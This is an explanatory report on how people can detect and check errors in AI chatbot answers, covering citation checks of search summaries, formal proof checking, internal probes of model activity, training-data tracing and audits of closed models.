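Every chatbot returns text, so users can always ask for a confidence figure, repeat or rephrase a question, and compare several models' answers. In a chat window they have to do this by hand. Developers who use a model's programming interface can automate it, though this requires extra queries.

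Word probabilities are harder to get. OpenAI's interface supplied them for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, so Villani and colleagues could test those models. According to *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not provide them. Mason and Anand report that early interfaces released word probabilities but most current leading models return only text. The probabilities remain available for many open models, even when another company runs them. Mason and Anand obtained the five most likely words at each step for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and three other models, and used them to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.88.

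A provider could also analyze the model's internal activity and show users only a warning next to doubtful answers. The warning would help users decide what to check, but they would have to trust it because they could not recompute it.

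## How can an answer be checked against outside evidence?

People can reasonably rely on an answer without knowing how a model produced it if the answer passes a check that does not depend on the model. For example, they can search a library catalogue for a dissertation the model mentions, and the result will be the same even if the model keeps repeating an invented title. Many chatbots and search engines now make checking easier by citing web pages next to their claims.

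### How cited answers come about

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches for documents that match the question, adds them to the prompt and has the model write an answer based on them (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*). Nothing forces the answer to match the documents, so the model can add a claim from its weights or attach a claim to the wrong page. Sadeddine and colleagues note that models may also cite a page that only quotes the original source, or invent a source.

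*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh and colleagues, was the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools for hallucinations. They put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a proposition. A correct statement of the law therefore counted if it was attributed to the wrong case. This makes sense because a lawyer has to show a court the authority for a claim. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

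Those figures describe products from 2024 and are a poor guide to today's versions. The most recent evidence on whether cited pages support the text comes from studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above search results.

### Comparing each claim with its source

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 popular searches run in March and April 2026. Grok 4.1, another company's model, checked the overviews. It first split each one into single claims and replaced pronouns with names, so that each claim made sense alone. It then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five verdicts.

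| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

One overview incorrectly stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Overall, 11% of claims fell into the last three groups. The average overview made about 13 claims. If the failures were spread evenly, about 22% of overviews of that length would have none, but 42% of all overviews had none, which suggests that unsupported claims cluster in some answers.

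The 11% failure rate is inexact. Two people checked 100 of the program's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98. But when they read 100 whole overviews, they found the program had missed about 17% of the facts, and nobody checked those against the sources. The program also couldn't read social media posts. If such posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused other false alarms, because the cited page had often changed by the time the program read it.

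### Why the estimates differ so much

Two other studies of AI Overviews found far less support. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times with questions from SimpleQA. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026.

| Study | Questions | Compared with | Claims supported |
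|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Popular searches | Full text of all cited pages | 89% |
| Webb | Obscure trivia | Only the passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, 44 words long on average | Pages cited for the statement | about 57% |

The last figure is a correction of a lower one. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an open model from Oumi, to judge 12,175 statements, and it accepted 47.1%. They also judged 100 statements by hand and found 67 of them supported. HallOumi had accepted 51 of these 67 (76%) and 3 of the other 33 (9%). If the true share of supported statements is s, HallOumi should accept

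0.76s + 0.09(1 − s)

of all statements. This equals 47.1% when s is about 57%. Because the correction depends on only 100 hand-checked statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%.

The standard of comparison seems to explain more of the gap than the difficulty of the questions does. Oumi counted a claim as supported only if the linked passage contained the evidence, although Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have read other parts of the page. The 67% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often a reader who follows the link will find the evidence there, but not of how often the evidence exists. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, but that probably accounts for only part of the gap, because HallOumi's acceptance rate in their own data fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The subject of the questions doesn't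 explain the gap, since Xu and colleagues found 95% of health claims supported.

Oumi sells tools for building checkers like the one it used, so it benefits from alarming results. Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble real searches and contains wrong answers. It also said that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The objection about real searches is partly valid, but it doesn't apply to Xu and colleagues, who used popular searches and still found unsupported claims.

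### Supported claims and true claims

A claim can be true even if the page it links to does not support it. In Oumi's test, 91% of overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% gave the correct answer and had every claim supported by the linked passages.

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how well an overview's statements were supported and how accurate it was. To measure accuracy, they had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and the overviews earned 54% of the available points. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with citations, at 40% and 39%. One possible explanation is that Gemini writes largely from its weights and the system then attaches pages that seem to match. Another is that some of the pages are out of date. It isn't clear from the study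 which explanation is right.

A link is therefore weak evidence for a claim until the reader opens it. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, and none of the cited pages contained that instruction. A parent could have found this out in a few minutes by opening the pages.

However, checking each sentence against its linked source doesn't show what an answer leaves out, such as a warning sign that a doctor would have mentioned. Of the accuracy points that the health overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors.

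### Tests and proof checkers

A machine can do much of the checking of computer code. A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it covers only the inputs somebody thought of. Property-based testing covers more inputs, because a tester states a rule that should hold for all of them, for example that sorting a list never changes its length, and a tool tries the program on many generated inputs. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that works out such rules and found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. People still had to validate the reports at length, because a model that guesses the wrong rule will report a bug in correct code.

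A mathematical proof can show that code meets its specification for every input. The specification is an exact statement of what the program must do, which a developer writes in a formal language such as Lean. A person or a model writes the proof, and a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine thoroughly, so nobody needs to understand the model to trust the proof.

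Outside checks allow people to trust work they could never read. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days. A mathematician who wants to rely on it can skip nearly all of those lines, but must confirm that the final statement and the definitions it uses express Fermat's claim.

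The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported similar work on ordinary software. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with random inputs to try to make it crash. Such testing can run for years without trying the one input that causes a failure, and Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

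According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. They establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input below 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They do not show that the libraries are free of bugs, and they do not cover code that the test programs never call.

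### When the specification is wrong

A proof checker can check whether a program meets its specification, but not whether the specification describes what people wanted. For example, a library for opening photographs could turn every picture upside down and still have a valid proof if its specification required only that it never crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it.

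Errors can also lie in parts that the proof assumes are correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes running a proved program 105 million times with AI-assisted testing. The tests found no memory errors in the application code but found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. This result is good evidence for proofs, since the tests found no bugs in the proved part, and an equally good reason to keep testing the rest.

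Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no formal specification. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that you can't verify a software design until you have a property to check. "This program never crashes" is such a property. Nobody has yet found a way to state "this is sound advice for a patient with chest pain" precisely enough for a proof checker, so a person has to judge the advice by other means.

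### Reliable results from an opaque process

Philosophers have asked more generally when it is reasonable to believe the output of a system whose workings nobody can follow. One answer comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people trust a thermometer this way. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computers and called it computational reliabilism. As Rathkopf describes it, an opaque computation can give people good grounds for belief if it is reliable. Evidence of its reliability includes benchmark results, calibration and the standards of the scientists who use it.

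Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous science also requires knowing how and why a model fails. Scientists usually can't trace an error in a deep neural network to any step in the computation. On his view, they must either find a way to inspect the model's workings or accept that their evidence is inadequate.

Rathkopf replies that the whole workflow has to be reliable, not the model alone. The workflow includes the model and the procedures that filter its outputs or show users how far to trust them. Suppose a librarian asks a chatbot for 100 references and deletes every one that is missing from a complete catalogue. If the chatbot invented 40, the remaining 60 are all real works. The list is now reliable in this one respect, although the chatbot is as unreliable as before and the librarian has no idea why it invents titles. The librarian only needs to know what kind of error to expect and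 to have a catalogue that does not depend on the chatbot. Rathkopf develops the argument with two scientific systems that handle their invented outputs in different ways.

### AlphaFold 3

Some parts of proteins, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no stable shape and keep changing with their surroundings. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting molecular structures, sometimes predicts a compact fold that these regions don't have, and the false fold looks as convincing as the model's correct predictions.

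Its developers first tried to prevent this by adding predictions from an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data, because that model draws disordered regions as long, loose loops. This greatly reduced the number of invented folds but did not eliminate them.

The workflow therefore also filters what the model produces. AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures for each molecule and ranks them to choose among them. The ranking depends partly on the "confidence head", a component trained to predict how far a candidate will differ from structures measured in the laboratory, and partly on rules based on chemistry and biology. Candidates lose points if atoms from different chains overlap, which is physically impossible, and gain points if more of the protein is exposed to the surrounding liquid, as disordered regions usually are.

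The winning structure comes with a confidence score for the neighbourhood of each atom, so a biologist can rely on some parts and ignore others. A low score often indicates a disordered region.

The confidence head is part of the same neural network as the generator, so it is not an independent check like a library catalogue, and it may miss the same errors that the generator makes. Users have reason to trust it because the developers tested both the ranking and the local scores on proteins that were not in the training data and found that they tracked accuracy. The developers could run that test only because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and already knew which regions are disordered.

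### SEEDS

SEEDS is a generative model for weather forecasting. Small errors in today's measurements grow into large differences within days, so forecasters run an ensemble of many simulations with slightly different starting points. If 30% of the simulations show rain, the first estimate of the chance of rain is 30%. Each conventional simulation takes a lot of computing, and estimating the chance of a rare event such as a cyclone requires many. SEEDS starts from a few conventional forecasts and uses a diffusion model to generate the rest of the ensemble, typically giving 512 global weather maps.

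A single map can't be wrong merely because the weather turns out differently, since it shows only one possibility. It is a hallucination if it shows weather that is physically impossible. For example, air pressure falls with height, and it falls more slowly in warm air because warm air is lighter. For dry air, the thickness of the layer between two pressures p₁ and p₂ is

h = (R·T/g) · ln(p₁/p₂)

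where T is the layer's average temperature in kelvin, g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is a constant for air. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, the layer is about 5,540 metres thick at an average of 0°C and about 5,340 metres thick at −10°C. A map that combined the first thickness with the second temperature would look normal, because each number is plausible on its own.

There are too many such relations to test them all on every map, and the developers of SEEDS acknowledge that they can't rule out hallucinations in individual maps. SEEDS generates so many maps that a single bad one has little effect, whereas AlphaFold 3 discards suspect outputs. Each map in a set of 512 contributes about 0.2% of the forecast. If 5% of the maps were nonsense, they could shift the estimated chance of rain by at most about 5 percentage points. This protection fails if hallucinations are common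 or if many maps share the same one, so the developers also correct known biases and compare the resulting probabilities with past weather that was not in the training data. Forecasters still need to know enough about the atmosphere to judge whether those past conditions are a good guide to the coming weather.

### Does a good record guarantee anything?

A model's past success does not guarantee future success. It may do well on a benchmark and fail as soon as conditions change. The philosopher Eamon Duede uses the term "brute inductivism" for trusting a model simply because it has worked so far.

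Rathkopf accepts that a record of past success isn't enough by itself, but replies that the scientists in these cases also know which conditions affect the model's performance. They can therefore judge whether the next case resembles those in which it succeeded. A weather model tested on thirty ordinary winters deserves trust in the next ordinary winter, but less after a huge volcanic eruption. Even when the cases are similar, the model may be wrong, as with any method of prediction.

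Duede thinks AI's own reliability matters less because AI is mainly a tool for discovery, suggesting hypotheses that scientists then test. This fits a chemist who makes a proposed molecule and measures it, but it fits weather forecasting badly. People can check a forecast by waiting, but they have to decide whether to evacuate a coast before the storm arrives.

Rathkopf's reply is much weaker for general chatbots. Their users ask about everything, so there is often no body of knowledge about when the model fails, and the provider can replace the model without notice. When Oumi tested the same 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Even careful checks of the older system's citations would therefore have been a misleading guide to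 the newer one's. Rathkopf similarly limits his own conclusion, holding that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around a generative model where mature knowledge of the subject is lacking.

### The cost of checking

Even where a good check exists, it has to be worth the effort. Suppose a task takes d minutes to do by hand, checking the model's version takes c minutes, and a share e of its versions turn out to be wrong and have to be done by hand after all. Ignoring the time spent on the prompt, the model saves time on average only if

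c + e·d < d, or c < (1 − e)·d

For a one-hour task and an error rate of 20%, the check must take less than 48 minutes.

Some answers take much less time to check than to produce. Looking up a reference takes a minute, while finding a suitable one may take an afternoon. But making sure that a summary of a 300-page report leaves out nothing important requires reading the report, after which writing the summary takes little longer. The time needed to check a proof varies. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes checking the mathematics behind a system called VEIL, which took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the system. The company considered the check worthwhile because it uncovered a real bug, but it did not save time.

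When models produce a lot of work, checking limits how much of it people can use. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6%. Anthropic described verification, disclosure and repair as the new bottleneck, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026).

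If the examined reports were a random sample, we should expect about 420 of the remaining 4,450 to be false alarms. If the firms started with the most convincing reports, the number is higher. In either case, we don't know which reports are the false alarms, so a developer who receives an unexamined report still has to investigate it. Checking the reported flaws also can't show how many flaws the model missed.

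Small samples are easy to overrate. If a user checks n random claims and finds no errors, the highest error rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 20 checked claims contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 error-free claims, and 1% takes about 300. These limits apply only to claims of the same kind from the same model.

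Someone with time for only a few checks will usually do better to start with the claims that would cause the most harm if they were false. In a text about a medicine, that means checking the dose before the year of its discovery. The results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because the checked claims are not a random sample.

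## What would the weights and the training data reveal about errors?

Anyone can look up a model's reference in a library catalogue, whether the model is open or closed. With the weights, researchers can also read the numbers the model computes while it writes an answer. If the developer has published the training data, they can search the text the model learned from. Methods that use the internal numbers usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than methods that don't, but the advantage ranges from large to almost nothing. Explaining why a particular answer was wrong is harder than detecting that it was.

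### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is wrong. To train one, researchers collect many answers, label each as right or wrong, and record the hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

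p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, and training sets the probe's own weights w and the constant b. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned the weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is then 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the predicted chance of an error is 82%.

A probe may pick up a pattern that accompanies errors but does not contribute to them. Researchers can test for causes by steering, which means adding a feature to the hidden state, or removing it, and seeing whether the output changes. A feature is a direction in the hidden states, a pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly and represents something such as a topic or a kind of name. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few patterns out of a large stock.

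### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate the names a model can recall facts about from those it can't. They questioned Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active on known names of all four kinds, such as "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another was active on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

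When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature had only a slight effect on average, but in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer a question about. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

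Anthropic found a similar mechanism in one of its closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever the model is in a conversation, and familiar names activate "known answer" features that suppress this default. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in a question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

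The researchers then examined an error that the model had made without any steering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features substantially, the model declined to answer. Apparently, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

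This is about as close as anyone has come to explaining a single hallucination, but the explanation is incomplete. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and in many of the experiments, features had to be made far stronger than they are in normal use. The analysis was done on a simplified replacement model, built from 30 million features, that only approximates Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

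### Detecting invented names

A detector can be useful without explaining an error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To get training labels, they had Claude search the web for each name in a large set of answers. On long answers from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which needs many repeated answers. A probe combined with small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90.

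If we accept false alarms on 10% of the real names, the stronger probe catches 72% of the invented ones. If 10 out of 100 names are invented, the probe flags about 7 of them, misses about 3 and wrongly flags about 9 real names. A flag is therefore a good reason to look a name up, but poor evidence that the name is invented. Obeso and colleagues consider this level of detection too unreliable for practical use. When they had models abstain at high probe scores, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

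The labels also contain errors. A person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 84%. The probes mainly target things that don't exist, so they may miss errors that wrongly connect two real things, such as the author and the paper in the Karpathy example.

Detectors of this kind can use hidden states from a model other than the one that wrote the text, so they can also check text from closed models. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, nevertheless describes them as better suited to open models. Obeso and colleagues fed one model's answers into another model with a probe attached, and the AUROC typically differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 from that of a probe on its own model's answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used the same approach to find unsupported text from several models, two of them closed. The approach works less well on text from larger models, which is a drawback for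 users of the leading closed models. This is probably because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some of the larger models' correct statements.

### Familiar is not the same as true

The name features suggest that hidden states may reflect how familiar a subject is rather than whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the error "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

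In the paper's examples, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston makes an unassociated error when it guesses that she was born in Portland. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago makes an associated error, because his name and the city often appear together. People make associated errors too. The paper's example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there rather than studied there.

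Probes on Llama 3 detected the unassociated errors well and the associated ones poorly. The table gives AUROCs for the best probe from this experiment and for the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues, each compared with the same test's best method that did not use hidden states.

| Test | Weights | Probe | Best method without hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, long factual answers | 70 billion | 0.87 | 0.71 (semantic entropy) |
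| Obeso and colleagues, long health answers | 70 billion | 0.87 | 0.65 (word entropy) |
| Obeso and colleagues, trivia | 70 billion | 0.95 | 0.84 (word entropy) |
| Obeso and colleagues, trivia | 8 billion | 0.92 | 0.94 (word entropy) |
| Cheang and colleagues, unassociated errors | 8 billion | 0.93 | 0.87 (Wikipedia page views) |
| Cheang and colleagues, associated errors | 8 billion | 0.69 | 0.49 (word probability) |

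The number of monthly visits to a subject's Wikipedia page matters most to ordinary users, because it is public and detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did. For questions about obscure subjects, someone who considers how well known the subject is therefore loses little by not seeing inside the model. For associated errors, the outside signals were useless and the probes were weak. These errors are common among answers about the best-known subjects, where people are least likely to expect them. Of those answers, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so about three in ten errors were of the kind that is hard to detect.

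*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a reason why it is hard to tell from a model's hidden states whether its answer is true. The hidden states must contain the decision to answer or decline, because the model's own computation determines it. But whether the answer is true also depends on the world, which the model may represent incorrectly. In that paper's experiments, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt, a gain that could be due to chance. According to *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025), internal signals often miss falsehoods that a model learned from its training data, because the model is confident in them.

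Besides familiarity, hidden states evidently contain some correct information that never reaches the text. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained a simple linear model on a language model's hidden states, using a few dozen examples with known values. The linear model often estimated economic statistics, especially less common ones, more accurately than the language model did in its written answers.

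### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Probes often do worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained a conventional probe for Gemma 2 2B on trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.77 on other trivia questions, 0.65 on a second set of questions and 0.54, close to guessing, on a set about obscure subjects.

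One explanation is that probes learn shortcuts. If the wrong answers in the training set happen to be longer, a probe can score well by measuring length, but it fails once that pattern disappears. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Each word followed right and wrong answers equally often, so the probe could not succeed by measuring length alone. The AUROC on the two unfamiliar sets rose to 0.74 and 0.65. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that detectors for models that describe pictures relied partly on another shortcut, a word's position in the text.

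Test design can also make a probe look better than it is. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for linear probes and at most 0.54 for methods that ask a question repeatedly. Aiersilan attributes the low scores to the test, which used paired right and wrong answers. Asking repeatedly shows how uncertain the model is about a question, but not which of two given answers is false. When *PARALLAX* (2026) tried to separate real detection from such effects, five published detectors scored close to chance. The best internal method kept a real advantage. It scored 0.73 on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 0.54 for word probabilities, and reached 0.81 with a model of 72 billion weights.

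Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states add to error detection beyond every other signal. They put cybersecurity questions to two open models and trained a detector on the wording of questions and answers, word probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for the other. When the models had to recall the official code for a security weakness or an attack technique, the gain was at most 0.004. There was little room for improvement, because for one model a detector could reach 0.98 using only the code the model named. A person at a chat window loses more than these figures suggest, because they have neither the word probabilities nor thousands of labelled answers.

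### Matching an answer to the training data

Researchers need the training data to find out where a false statement came from, because probes don't show this. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with everything the model was trained on. For the version with 32 billion weights, this is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

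The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow, much like a dictionary. The program looks up where a stretch of the answer would fall in the index. One of the two entries next to that place must have the longest match with the stretch, counting from its first word. If each step halves the part left to search, finding a place among 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

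Most matches are ordinary phrases, so the tool keeps only those that are long or contain rare words. For an answer of 460 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely they fit the question and the answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the same words in several training documents, and a reader could open one and follow a link to the original web page.

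If such a statement were false, a match would suggest that the model had copied it. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output, or as evidence that it is true. The model may have put the sentence together from other documents that express the same idea differently. And if 40 documents contain the same falsehood, the model would probably have repeated it even if any one of them had been missing.

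A missing match doesn't prove that the model invented the statement either, because the source may have used different words. In code, each renamed variable interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer code passages first after the variables were renamed.

Showing that a document caused an answer requires showing that the model would have answered differently without it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document, but this is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect instead. The method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts copies of the model in opposite directions and compares how well they predict each training example. Its estimates agreed closely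 with the results of retraining. But different methods can attribute the same answer to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

### Open weights without open data

Researchers can probe and steer Llama and Gemma models, but without the training data they often have to guess what the models learned from. Ferrando and colleagues tested their name features on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, but still could not rule out that some of the titles appeared in the training data. Cheang and colleagues could not count how often each name occurred in the training data, so they used Wikipedia page views instead.

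Open weights have a practical advantage for investigating errors because a downloaded model stays the same, while a provider can replace a closed one. An investigator can put the same question to the downloaded version months later and change one word at a time.

The equipment need not be expensive. Aiersilan's experiments run on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory, which many gaming computers have. Fewer people have the skills. Training a probe takes programming and thousands of labelled answers, although Obeso and colleagues have published theirs. Tracing features as Lindsey and colleagues did requires building a replacement model first, and even their finished interface takes time to learn. Anyone can use OLMoTrace on a public website, but only for OLMo's answers. Someone harmed by a false answer would therefore usually need an expert, and if the answer came from a closed model,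 the expert would need the provider's cooperation.

### Tracing one error to a correctable cause

Even if an expert has the weights, the training data and the exact question, the model's answer may have depended on chance. If the model answers the question correctly 70% of the time and wrongly 30% of the time, the expert can explain why wrong answers are that likely, but the immediate cause of this one was a random draw that nobody could have corrected.

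Falsehoods copied from the training data are the easiest errors to trace. If one document contains the falsehood in nearly the same words, it is a plausible source. The developer could have left that document out, but this would have been practical only if the developer had some way to recognise the falsehood among billions of documents. Proving that leaving it out would have changed the answer requires retraining the model without it or using a well-tested estimate of its effect.

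When a model invents an answer, the expert might find that the training data never mention the relevant fact, and that suppressing the model's "known answer" features makes it decline to answer. Anthropic's researchers showed that suppression had this effect in the Karpathy case. But a developer can't simply remove these features, because they also allow the model to answer questions about Michael Jordan.

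Retraining also has drawbacks. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

The weights and training data can sometimes show how an error arose, but they can rarely show that a particular correction would have prevented it without making some correct answers wrong. They are more useful for showing that a developer could have made a whole class of errors less common.

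## What can auditors and regulators find out about a closed model?

Most people lack the access and skills to examine a model's weights, so they depend on someone else to test it. The simplest audit needs no cooperation from the provider. An auditor asks the model a random sample of the kind of questions users ask, checks every answer against outside evidence and counts the false ones.

### What a sample of answers shows

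As with a user's own spot checks, an auditor who checks 300 answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the auditor finds errors, this upper limit is higher.

| False answers among 300 | Highest error rate compatible with this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

These limits hold only if the trials are independent and the auditor recognises every false answer. If the auditor writes only 30 questions and asks each in ten phrasings, the 300 answers may contain little more information than 30, and the limit for an error-free result is then closer to 10%. An auditor who overlooks one in five false answers has to raise the limit from 1% to 1.25%.

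The result holds only for the kinds of questions in the sample. If 30 of the 300 questions concerned medicines, a perfect score is still consistent with an error rate of almost 10% on medicines.

An audit's result also holds only for the version the auditor tested. Providers change weights, safety filters and hidden instructions after release, and deployers change the documents a system draws on. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF* that the system a regulator inspects may therefore not be the one that runs the following week. If checking an answer takes five minutes, repeating a 300-question audit takes 25 hours.

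Very low error rates are almost impossible to confirm this way. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed in a settlement to disclose what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

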